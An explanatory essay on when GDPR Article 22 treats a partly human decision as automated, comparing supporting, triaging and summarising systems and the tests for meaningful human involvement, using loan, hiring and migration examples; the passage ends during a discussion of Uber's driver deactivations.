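# Supporting, triaging and summarising systems: how automation enters human decisions and when the law treats the result as automated

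## Automated decisions and the legal line around them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Banks use it to grant credit, employers to sift job applications, and public authorities to pay benefits or look for fraud. People and software usually share the work. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) sorted these shared processes into three types: software can support a human's decision on a case, triage cases between routes, or summarise several human judgements into one result. The sorting matters because European data protection law has a special rule for decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, and it is often hard to tell whether a shared process falls under it.

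Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. A credit agency's software turns her payment history into a score and sends it to the bank. The bank's own software compares the score with a cut-off and marks her file for refusal. A clerk opens the file, looks at it for a minute and sends the letter. It is hard to say who made the decision. The clerk sent the refusal but may never have overruled the software. The cut-off settled the outcome, but a manager chose it long before she applied. The agency produced the score that the refusal depended on, though it has no say in whether the bank lends.

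The score is a product of profiling, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, divides the process into data processing, profiling and then the decision. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of an insurer whose software reads drivers' social media posts and classes the drivers as safe or unsafe. Producing the risk score is profiling, and basing the premium on that score with no meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making.

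The bank clerk is a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a process that software otherwise runs. The whole chain is a multi-stage process in which the score comes earlier (upstream) and the refusal letter comes later (downstream).

### The three elements of Article 22(1)

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right against decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing can include profiling. The rule applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has such an effect.

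First, there has to be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, follows the legal scholar Lee Bygrave in reading it broadly, as a binding stance towards a person. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a review of more than 70 rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents, add that it must be formal enough to be distinguished from the steps that prepare or support it. The bank's refusal clearly meets these criteria. The agency's score is a harder case, although the EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a score can itself be the decision when it plays a determining role in what the bank does.

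The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidelines, a decision meets this test when no human is meaningfully involved in it. A person who rubber-stamps the output without the authority or competence to change it does not count. A process falls outside the rule if a human reviews the output and takes other factors into account before deciding. The regulators rejected a literal reading of the phrase "without any human intervention" in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble. That reading would let a bank escape the rule by having a clerk press a button.

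A legal effect is a change to someone's legal status or rights, including contractual rights. The regulators' examples are cancelling a contract, denying a social benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The guidelines' criteria are whether a decision can significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, so the loan case meets at least the effects requirement.

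SyRI was a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. Campaigners argued in court that submitting a risk report about someone was a decision within the meaning of Article 22. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that a report had a significant effect on the person but no legal effect. The court did not decide whether this met the definition in Article 22, and instead weighed the effect under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

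The effect need not be bad for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The parallel rule in the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police and criminal justice, refers to "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 does not. Palmiotto, following Veale and Binns, concludes that Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, such as when software grants a visa by itself.

### When software may decide alone

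Article 22(2) lifts the rule in three situations: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

Regulators disagree about what "necessary" means in the first of these. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, reads it strictly. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must show that it cannot deliver the main subject of the contract without this processing, and must look for less intrusive means that would work as well. The UK regulator has taken a looser view, accepting automation that is a targeted and reasonable way of meeting the contract. Regulators also differ on recruitment. The European guidelines accept that an employer with a very large number of applicants may need software to draw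 up a shortlist. The authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg wrote in 2020 that employers need applicants' prior consent to use software that rejects them after analysing the writing in their CVs and cover letters.

Estonia uses the second exception. Its Unemployment Insurance Act lets the state fund award or reject benefits by software alone, after a scan of government databases. The fund must tell applicants that the decision was automated and that they can ask for a hearing and an internal review. The third exception is narrow because it requires valid consent. In May 2021 Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation ruled on a platform that gave people a "reputational rating" calculated from documents they had uploaded. The court held that uploading the documents was not valid consent to the scoring if people did not know the logic behind it.

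Article 22(4) further restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. A decision under any of the exceptions may be based on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards.

Where a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to put their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The human intervention in Article 22(3) comes after the software has decided, when the person asks for it. The bank clerk, by contrast, acts before any decision exists, and if the clerk's involvement is meaningful, Article 22 does not apply and the applicant has no right under it to a review.

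Regulators enforce these safeguards. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that the Italian authority found against the delivery company Foodinho because its riders had no procedure, such as a dedicated channel, for using their Article 22(3) rights. It also found that Deliveroo had failed to systematically check that its automated decisions about riders were accurate.

### What a person gains, and what remains without it

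People covered by the rule have protections that others lack. The controller may automate the decision only under one of the three exceptions, and where that exception is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

Under Article 13, the controller must tell people in advance if it uses solely automated decision-making, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences. Article 15 lets them ask for the same information afterwards. Recital 71 also mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision, but recitals are not binding in the way articles are, and scholars argued for years over whether such a right existed. The Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It read Article 15 as entitling people to an explanation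 of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Companies can still raise trade secrets, and *The explanation dialogues* (2025) points out that Recital 63 offers these some protection.

The rest of the GDPR applies even when Article 22 does not. The ICO's *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?* says that organisations must still follow the data protection principles and have a lawful basis when a human is involved. The principles include fairness, accuracy, transparency and using no more data than the purpose requires. People can still ask for a copy of their data and object to profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests. Article 35(3)(a), which concerns systematic and extensive evaluation of people, does not contain the word "solely", so having a clerk at the end of the process does not remove the duty to carry out an impact assessment.

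These general duties can be enough to stop a system. When exams were cancelled during the pandemic in 2020, the International Baccalaureate Office graded pupils partly on their "school context" and on historical data. The Norwegian regulator announced that it intended to order corrections. It considered such grades unfair and inaccurate because they did not reflect what the individual pupil had achieved. Authorities in France and Sweden stopped schools from using live facial recognition because it lacked a lawful ground and was disproportionate. They did not examine Article 22.

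National constitutions can impose further requirements. Slovakia's tax authority ran a system that received every shop receipt and drew up risk profiles of traders, which staff used to choose whom to inspect. The country's Constitutional Court ruled in November 2021 that such assessments needed specific legal authorisation, checks on error rates and a means of redress. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna read the ruling as placing these assessments outside Article 22.

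The practical difference for the refused borrower is that the general duties give her no right to insist that somebody look at her case again.

### From the 1995 Directive to the GDPR

The rule is older than most of the technology it now covers. France's 1978 data protection act prohibited certain judicial, administrative and private decisions based on automated profiles of a person's personality, and gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning. The EU adopted the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, the direct predecessor of Article 22.

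Article 15 differed from Article 22 in two main ways. It had no exception for consent, and it covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, whereas Article 22 can apply without profiling. In 1998 the French Cour de cassation relied on the second condition in a criminal case in which computers had compared a physiotherapist's treatments and fees with those of colleagues. It held that Article 15 did not apply because nobody had carried out the analysis to define the defendant's personality. Twenty years later the Italian regulator took a broader view of profiling under its national version of the rule, and fined a car-sharing service €60,000 for calculating personalised rates from its users' habits. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), notes that the old provision was little used in practice, and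 that some call its successor "the Kafka provision".

That nickname fits part of the rationale. Palmiotto identifies a fear that fully automated processes harm human dignity and let officials and managers abdicate responsibility for what they do to people. Recital 71 adds more practical concerns about inaccurate data, security and discrimination. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, find a clear policy preference in the GDPR for keeping humans in the loop. That preference makes sense only if the human contributes something, because a clerk who always agrees with the software protects neither dignity nor accountability.

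### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Article 22 is worded as a right, which led to a long argument over whether it is a right that a person must exercise or a prohibition. Under the first reading, the bank may automate its refusals until somebody objects, whereas a prohibition would stop it from starting unless an exception applied. A right to object offers little to people who do not know that software decided their case. Member states had already disagreed about this under the 1995 Directive, when Belgium wrote a prohibition into national law and Sweden read the provision as a right to opt out.

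The EDPB came down on the side of prohibition in 2018. In its words, "This prohibition applies whether or not the data subject takes an action", the data subject being the person the data concern. The Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA, where it described a prohibition in principle that nobody needs to invoke individually. For the GDPR as it now stands, that all but ends the dispute. (The UK has since replaced its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow more.)

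The text of Article 22 may change, however. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, and several member states also resisted. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves both the prohibition and "the rights-based nature" of the provision.

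Under the change that survived in that compromise, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even though a human could have taken it, according to the draft recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated May. That would remove one of the stronger arguments against an online lender that automates simply because it is cheaper, and it may matter more in practice than the label on the first paragraph. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects that position in February 2027. The existing text applies until the institutions agree.

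### One decision, several steps

The conditions in Article 22(1) all apply to "a decision", as though a person or software decided the case at a single moment. A lawyer has to find that moment before asking whether a human was meaningfully involved, but real processes seldom have one. Palmiotto studied automation in migration and asylum and found that in most cases the systems took over parts of the work and left other parts to officials.

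Small changes to the loan example make the law harder to apply. The bank might send only borderline files to the clerk and let software handle the rest. The software might remove the cheaper loans from the clerk's screen, leaving the clerk free to choose only among the others. It may also be unclear whether a step counts as significant because it could have led to a refusal, or only if it did. Binns and Veale raised such complications in 2021 and expected courts and regulators to struggle to find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article in Jotwell in 2022, thought the most significant problem was perhaps the law's focus on the final step, since earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to whoever makes the last one.

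## The three types and how to tell them apart

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale looked first at the whole process and then asked where in it a decision might lie. They distinguished single-step automated decision-making, in which software turns data directly into a decision, from multi-stage profiling systems. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, quote Binns and Veale's explanation that human intervention and a decision's significance can be "stratified by stages or by particular decision outcomes". Human involvement can therefore vary with the stage and the case. A person may take part at one stage but not the next, or may check every refusal but none of the approvals.

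Supporting, triaging and summarising are three ways of arranging software and people in a decision process. They differ mainly in the order in which the software and the people act, and in what one passes to the other.

### Inputs, outputs and the place of the human

A supporting system takes in data about a case and produces information, such as a score or a recommendation, for the person who will decide it. That person looks at every case after the software has processed it. Palmiotto quotes Binns and Veale's description of the output as "one source of information amongst others under consideration". In one of their examples, an employer's software scores job candidates. The employer adds the score to the information the recruiter already has and does not use it to filter applications. Candidates deal with the recruiter and will probably never see the score or learn how much it influenced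 the recruiter.

A triaging system also starts from data about a case, but it uses them to assign the case to a category. In Binns and Veale's words, that category determines "the future decision pathway that the case continues along". The term comes from medicine, where emergency staff sort patients by how urgently they need care. The UK used this kind of triage in the EU Settlement Scheme, through which European residents applied to stay in the country after Brexit. The scheme had received more than 7.2 million applications by the end of March 2023. Software categorised the applications and assigned them to caseworkers according to skills and experience, with more complex cases going to more senior officers. A caseworker then made the final decision. Applicants learned the outcome but did not see how their cases had been sorted. In other triaging systems, the category determines how closely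 an official examines a case, or whether software handles it alone (selective automation).

In a summarising system, people make their judgements first, and software then combines them into one result, such as an average mark, a ranking or a pass. Somebody may act on that result, but nobody has to. The person affected may have met everyone who judged them and still know nothing about the formula that combined the judgements.

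| | Supporting | Triaging | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Data about a case | Data about each incoming case | Several people's judgements of one person |
| What comes out | A score, recommendation or other information | A route, a reviewer or a level of scrutiny | One combined result |
| Where the human stands | After the software, on every case | After the software, on the cases that reach a human route | Before the software |
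| What the person affected does not see | The score and its influence on the human | The sorting, and the routes the case did not take | The weights, the formula and the cut-off |

When it is unclear which type a system belongs to, it helps to imagine changing the software while every human opinion stays the same. With a supporting system, the outcome stays the same, because the output can affect the case only by changing somebody's mind. With a triaging system, the change affects who gets a human opinion at all, or whose opinion they get. With a summarising system, the outcome can change even though no judge has changed their mind.

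### One firm, 1,000 applicants

Suppose a firm has ten jobs to fill and receives 1,000 applications. Its software scores each application from 0 to 100.

In the supporting version, a recruiter reads all 1,000 applications with the score beside each one. At six minutes per application, this takes 100 hours. One applicant scores 35 because of a three-year gap in her employment. The recruiter reads in her cover letter that she was caring for a parent, disregards the gap and invites her to an interview. The score was wrong, or at least unhelpful, but it didn't harm her because the recruiter read the letter.

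The triaging version uses the same software and scores, but the firm now passes only the 200 highest-scoring applications to the recruiter and sends the other 800 applicants a rejection. The recruiter spends 20 hours reading. The woman with the employment gap is among the 800, and her cover letter goes unread. The recruiter can decide freely about the 200 applicants but has no say over the rest. An auditor who examined only the files the recruiter received would find careful human review in every one and miss the 800 applications rejected without it.

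For the summarising version, leave the score aside and suppose that three people interview each candidate: the manager of the team, a future colleague and someone from personnel. Each gives a mark out of 10. Software multiplies the manager's mark by 0.5, the colleague's by 0.3 and the personnel officer's by 0.2, adds the results and passes anyone with at least 6.5. Take two candidates:

| | Manager | Colleague | Personnel | Weighted total | Simple average |
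|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Candidate B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Candidate A passes and candidate B fails. If the firm had weighted the three interviewers equally, B would have passed and A would have failed with the same marks and cut-off. None of the interviewers rejected B. Two of them gave B more than the pass mark, though they may not know what the pass mark is. Whoever chose the weights influenced the outcome more than the personnel officer did, but did so before either candidate applied and without knowing anything about either candidate.

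Firms can use these arrangements in sequence. For example, software alone might reject 800 of 1,000 applicants. A recruiter then reads the remaining 200 applications alongside their scores, rejects 160 and invites 40 to interview. Three interviewers mark each of the 40, and a formula uses those marks to reject 30 and pass ten. All 990 rejected applicants may receive the same letter, whichever stage they were rejected at.

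The firm can truthfully say that nobody gets a job without a recruiter reading their application and three interviews. But this describes only the ten successful candidates, and it can be true even if no human read the applications of four in five of those rejected. The recruiter is also unlikely to notice when the software gives suitable people low scores, because those people are not among the 200. The recruiter can discover only the opposite mistake, an unsuitable applicant with a high score.

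### The five complications

Binns and Veale used stylised examples of such processes to show where Article 22 becomes hard to apply. They raised five complications:

1. A process may have adequate human input in general and still leave software alone to deal with some of the people in it.
2. The law does not make clear which step in a process is the decision.
3. A decision might count as significant because of the effects it could have had on a person, or only because of the effects it did have.
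4. An automated step upstream can rule out certain outcomes before a human downstream gets to choose.
5. Attention to the final step can distract from the status and importance of the steps that came before it.

In her Jotwell review, Hildebrandt repeats their caution that the five are distinct but probably interrelated in practice. The chained hiring process supports this. The 800 rejections are a case of selective automation, but they also raise the question of where the decision lies, because a lawyer for the firm could describe the sorting as mere preparation for the recruiter's choice.

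### Two categories before three

Binns had earlier used a simpler division between decision support and full automation in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, a 2019 set of slides for lawyers. Decision support gives a human decision-maker additional information, as when a parole officer receives a risk score to help assess an offender. A fully automated system takes a decision and acts on it without human input, such as software that assesses and approves a visa application.

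The simple division between solely and partly automated systems appeals to lawyers because it follows the word "solely" in Article 22. *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, divides hiring tools in a similar way and notes that employers use both kinds at various stages of recruitment. But the systems that the three types distinguish are all either partly automated, or solely automated for some applicants and partly automated for others.

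The 2019 slides already contain the cases that do not fit. Binns pointed out that an initial automated stage may determine which human makes the assessment. That stage then settles "the type and quality of human judgement" a person gets, even if no decision goes ahead without a human. He added that upstream automation may fetter downstream discretion. In English public law, to "fetter" discretion is to tie an official's hands in advance. His last question to the lawyers was where the decision was and who or what had made it. The triaging type describes the arrangement that prompted this question.

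Neither version of the classification depends on how advanced the software is. Binns distinguished rule-based systems, which apply instructions people wrote, from statistical systems, which learn patterns from past cases. A rule might make anyone with more than five years' residence eligible for settled status. A statistical model might estimate how closely a benefits application resembles earlier fraudulent ones. Either kind of system could support an official or sort the official's caseload, and the summarising formula in the hiring example is only three multiplications and a sum. Hildebrandt concludes from Binns and Veale's work that laws covering only data-driven systems will leave gaps in protection, because simple deterministic tools also shape decisions.

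### Palmiotto's triage, suspicion and evidence

Palmiotto started instead from the work of Derya Ozkul, a researcher who had mapped the technology that European states use in migration and asylum, drawing on parliamentary questions, interviews with officials and freedom of information requests. To classify the many systems that left part of the work to officials, Palmiotto asked what the authorities had automated and for what purpose. This produced three categories, in addition to solely automated decisions.

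Automated triage, in her sense, covers software that organises the work of an office. Her main example is the EU Settlement Scheme, and she also cites a Dutch system that assigns appeals to lawyers. The European Commission regards this kind of case management as low-risk because it expects officials to redirect any unsuitable cases they receive. Palmiotto is more concerned, because a hospital patient given a green code instead of a red one may come to serious harm even if every doctor acts properly on the code. The Commission's argument also assumes that each misdirected case reaches an official who could redirect it, but the 800 applications in the hiring example never reach a person.

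Automated suspicion marks people out for investigation. Since 2019 the UK Home Office has used a tool to detect sham marriages. It sorts couples who want to marry into green and red categories, and a red result can lead to interviews and home visits. The Home Office calls this triage too, but Palmiotto thinks the word diverts attention from the tool's purpose. Sending officials to a couple's home is very different from sending a file to an experienced caseworker. She argues that the law should require suspicion to be individual and reasonable, whether a person or a machine raises it.

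The third category, automated evidence, covers output that an authority uses to prove a fact. Canada's Refugee Protection Division withdrew refugee status from two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding, mainly from a facial recognition photo comparison, that they were Kenyan and not Somali. Germany's immigration authority uses a tool that analyses a recording of an asylum seeker's speech and gives probabilities, such as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic, which go into the case file. In both examples an official decides and the software only contributes, so Binns and Veale's supporting type would cover them. Palmiotto uses a separate category because the rules of evidence apply to output used as evidence, and the person has a right to see it and answer it. These rights matter when the software is unreliable. Britain's Home Office relied on voice recognition software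 when it alleged that tens of thousands of students had cheated in an English test, and audits and experts later showed that the software was full of errors.

The two classifications partly overlap. Binns and Veale's triaging type covers both Palmiotto's triage and her suspicion, since the software routes cases in both. Their supporting type is broader than her evidence, because a recruiter's score may influence a choice without proving any particular fact. She has no category for summarising, perhaps because one official usually decides a case in her field, whereas hiring panels and examination boards routinely combine several people's marks. The position of the human is the more useful guide to whether Article 22 applies. Palmiotto's categories are better suited to a lawyer who has concluded that it does not apply and needs to know what other rights the person has.

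### Counting the questions a machine puts to a human

A third classification, proposed by Chiodo, Müller and colleagues in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can work out. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause, ask an outside source a question and carry on with the answer. In their model, the software is the machine and the human is the source. They count a question as a "real query" only if the answer can matter, which means that the computation must branch at that point and the branches must not all lead to the same set of possible results.

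They then sort systems by how many real queries the human receives:

- In trivial monitoring there are none, and the human can only let the software finish or stop it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the human's answer is the result.
- In involved interaction there are more than one, possibly without any limit set in advance, and work passes back and forth.

Their example is a route planner in a car. A driver who can only accept or reject one proposed route is doing trivial monitoring. A driver who picks from several proposed routes is taking an endpoint action. A driver who works with the planner on everything from the choice of destination to the number of stops is in an involved interaction.

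Under the scheme, a clerk who can only send or withhold the software's letter is monitoring. A recruiter who reads the file and chooses between inviting and rejecting performs an endpoint action, so the recruiter's involvement counts for more, at least on paper. Binns and Veale's supporting type covers both if one considers only the order of steps, since a human acts last in each.

In the triaging version of the hiring process, the categories of Chiodo and colleagues have to be applied to each route separately. For the 200 applicants who reach the recruiter, the recruiter's involvement is an endpoint action. The software refers none of the other 800 to a person, an arrangement that Chiodo and colleagues call human-out-of-the-loop and leave aside.

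Summarising fits less well. The interviewers answer a fixed number of questions, and the formula then calculates the result. This is more than an endpoint action, but it lacks the open-ended exchange that involved interaction usually means. Mathematicians have names for such intermediate forms, but Chiodo and colleagues chose not to study them. Their notion of a real query is still useful here, because an interviewer's mark can turn out to make no difference. If the manager gives a candidate 9 and the colleague gives 7, the weighted total is already 6.6, above the cut-off of 6.5. The personnel officer can then award any mark from 0 to 10 without affecting the result.

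Chiodo and colleagues expect the systems that rely most on human input to have the greatest potential for safety and transparency. Summarising fits that view poorly, because it can involve a great deal of human input and still leave nobody to look at the result. They acknowledge that a system might ask a human pointless questions or ignore the answers, and that it is hard to tell from outside which kind of system is in use. They also accept that the mathematics can leave out what matters to a person. For example, answering twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey provides the same information as choosing one route from a list of 1,048,576, but no driver could use such a list.

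### Does a type belong to the tool or to its use?

One might object that a tool has no type, because a score of 62 has no effect until somebody decides how to use it. In the hiring example, the same software supported a recruiter in one version and triaged applicants in the next, with no change to its code. The firm could also feed the score into the interview formula as a fourth mark. Palmiotto makes a similar point about the law, writing that Article 22 depends on how an authority uses a system in a concrete case and not on the type of system.

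Palmiotto accepts that her categories can overlap, because the same tool can have two uses. The Home Office's marriage tool mainly flags couples for investigation, but its risk assessment stays available afterwards. If one of the partners applies for permanent residence, perhaps years later, the caseworker, who may be a different official, can consider the assessment as evidence in that decision.

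The objection is correct about tools, and it is a good reason to distrust a supplier who sells a product as "decision support". It is a weaker objection to Binns and Veale's types, because those describe processes, including how a tool is used. Their example of a supporting system is an employer who has a candidate score but does not use it to sift applicants. If the employer did sift with the score, the example would no longer belong to the type.

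A harder problem behind the objection is that the way a system is used can change without anyone deciding to change it. The recruiter with 1,000 applications and 100 hours of reading can sort her list by score, so she does, and starts at the top. By the 200th application she has more good candidates than she can interview, and she stops. Under the firm's policy, recruiters are still supposed to read every application and use the score only for information. But 800 applications have gone unread because of their scores, as in the triaging version, except that no manager chose the cut-off. If a colleague reads all of hers, the firm is running two types of process for the same jobs, and which one an applicant gets depends on whose list they are on.

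This matters because some legal duties, such as the duty to give notice under Article 13, apply before the use begins. The firm can meet that duty only by predicting how its recruiters will behave. The policy document is weak evidence of their behaviour. Records of which files they opened, in what order and for how long would be better evidence.

The types also overlap, even when everyone uses a system as intended, because summarising describes what goes into the software and triaging describes what comes out. A formula that combines interview marks and determines who reaches a final round both summarises and triages. If the firm instead gives the total to a director who may depart from it, the total becomes a supporting score. Classifying each step by what enters it and what happens next is therefore safer than looking for one label for the whole process.

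Some tools are still hard to classify. Davis and Schwemer imagine an application called LEGALESE, which finds similar earlier cases for a public official deciding, for example, whether someone should receive a welfare benefit. It seems to offer only the mildest kind of support, because it produces no score and doesn't route people to different procedures, but the official will reason from the cases it finds and is unlikely to look for any it missed. Davis and Schwemer would read "decision" broadly enough to include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for a person. On that reading, the "supporting" label would not by itself keep a tool outside Article 22.

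Organisations tend to choose the label that carries the fewest obligations. When the ICO looked at automated recruitment, most employers thought they were using their tools for decision support, but the regulator found that solely automated decisions were taking place.

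## Supporting systems and the test of meaningful human involvement

An employer who calls a tool "decision support" implies that the staff who use it are free to decide against it and sometimes will. Whether this is true depends on the steps between the applicant's data and the outcome. Reviewers can lose that freedom at almost any of these steps, often without anyone intending it.

### From the data to the file note

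Even if the bank in the loan example really wants its clerk to decide, the process starts with data on the applicant's income, debts and payment history. If she paid late for three months because her employer went bankrupt, the data will contain the late payments but probably not the bankruptcy. The clerk can correct for that only by learning of the bankruptcy some other way.

The software then turns the data into a score or a recommendation. If it gives a score of 540, the clerk still has to judge what that means for this applicant. If it recommends refusal, it has already applied the bank's cut-off, so a clerk who disagrees contradicts the bank's policy as well as the software.

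Next, the clerk sees the result on a screen, and the screen's design can affect the decision. The score may appear before or after the clerk reads the application, with or without the factors that lowered it. "Refuse" may already be ticked by default, so that one click confirms it, while approval might require a written justification and a manager's signature. The clerk is free to choose either outcome, but approving would then take much more work than refusing.

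The fourth step is to look at other evidence, such as the applicant's letter, her bank statements or a phone call. A clerk who sees only the score, and is told to refuse anyone below 550, only passes on the software's result. Whether the clerk makes a real decision can differ from one applicant to the next. If the bank gives clerks discretion between 500 and 600 but none below 500, the same clerk decides whether to accept an applicant who scores 540 but has no say over one who scores 450.

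The clerk also needs time to decide. Suppose a clerk has seven hours a day for 60 files and takes five minutes to read each one. Reading takes 300 of the 420 minutes. If each override takes another 15 minutes of forms and signatures, the remaining two hours allow eight overrides a day. If the target rises to 80 files, reading takes 400 minutes, and the remaining 20 allow only one override. The software and the clerk's formal authority have not changed, but if the software gets ten files wrong, the clerk can correct only one, even after spotting all ten.

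Authority also depends on what happens to the clerk afterwards. If the clerk approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, the file shows who approved it, but if the clerk goes along with a mistaken refusal, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid. A clerk who wants to avoid trouble will therefore tend to agree with the software. This incentive is separate from the automation bias that experimenters find in reviewers who have nothing at stake.

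The last step is recording the decision. If the log holds only the outcome and the clerk's initials, no one can tell from it a year later whether anyone read the letter or why the clerk agreed with the score.

### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

The main test is in WP251, the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the EDPB endorsed them on the day the GDPR took effect. Under WP251, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines still treat a decision as solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people and have no actual influence on the result. Under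 the guidelines, controllers should also record in their impact assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage.

The guidelines thus consider both what a reviewer has the authority to do and what the reviewer actually does. A clerk who can overrule the software but agrees with it 1,000 times out of 1,000 may have had no influence on the decisions. Yet if the software was right each time, the clerk was right to agree. The agreement rate alone cannot show whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful, so a court or regulator has to look at how the clerk reached each decision.

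In the rulings that Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna collected, national authorities looked beyond the individual reviewer to the organisation around the system, including reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies. In 2021, for example, the Portuguese regulator examined software that monitored students during online exams and scored their behaviour for signs of cheating. Lecturers received the scores and had the final say, but they had no guidance on what the scores meant, and the regulator feared that they would routinely confirm the software's results. The legal scholar Sümeyye Elif Biber gives a theoretical reason for this wider view, arguing that automated decision-making is a socio-technical practice made up of people and routines as well as code.

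The wider view matters because none of the guidelines' requirements directly covers working time, targets or screen layout. A lawyer for the refused borrower would have to argue that a clerk whose workload allows only one override a day has no actual influence on the other 79 files. The argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence about the bank's internal routines, which the borrower is unlikely to have.

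### The UK draft on training, timing and spot checks

In the UK the test is now part of the legislation. Since February 2026, a decision there counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator set out what it takes this to mean in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft dated 31 March. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
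- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The law firm Slaughter and May sees the stronger emphasis on the reviewer's capacity as one of the draft's new features. The older European word "competence" could mean competence in lending or refugee law, but under the British draft the reviewer should also understand the system. This makes sense for a clerk who has to judge when a score deserves little weight, but less sense for an experienced loan officer who reads every file closely, knows nothing about the model and gives its score little weight. She would fail the fourth criterion even though her involvement is plainly meaningful in the ordinary sense. The ICO says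 the list is not exhaustive but expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person.

Under the draft, a human must act before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while it can still be changed. Typing in the data does not count, and neither does designing the system, because designers work long before there is any individual case. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides in real time whether to raise customers' credit limits, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement there. It does find meaningful involvement in another example, where a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late and a personnel manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

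The two examples differ in when the human acts and in how many cases a human sees. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because some decisions will get no check at all. If a bank checks 5% of its refusals, the other 95% are solely automated. A good result in the sample is evidence that the software works, but it does not give applicants outside the sample a human decision.

A bank might also argue that its cut-off of 550 is just a simple rule set by a human. Under the draft, software that merely applies such a rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, does not make a decision of its own. The bank's cut-off probably doesn't qualify, because the score it applies to is itself an evaluation of personal information. The loan is much closer to the ICO's example of a lettings platform that assesses would-be tenants using their payment behaviour and ratings by earlier landlords.

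The five criteria, like the European ones, do not include workload. But an organisation has to keep a record of how the human was involved, and an accurate record would show how the 80-file target affected that involvement.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions among the regulator's next steps. A statutory code of practice is also due. Organisations already have to comply with the legislation, but the guidance's detail on training and spot checks could change.

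### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The best-known court ruling on a reviewer's role concerns drivers who lost their accounts with Uber. Uber had told them they had broken its terms by committing fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, they lost significant income, and nobody at the company had personal contact with them. Uber treated the decisions as final.

Uber denied that software had made these decisions. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, summarises Uber's account that anti-fraud software flagged a driver and two members of a risk team in Kraków then dealt with the case. As described, this is a supporting system with better safeguards than many, since it needs two people where the bank has one clerk. The district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's account in March 2021.

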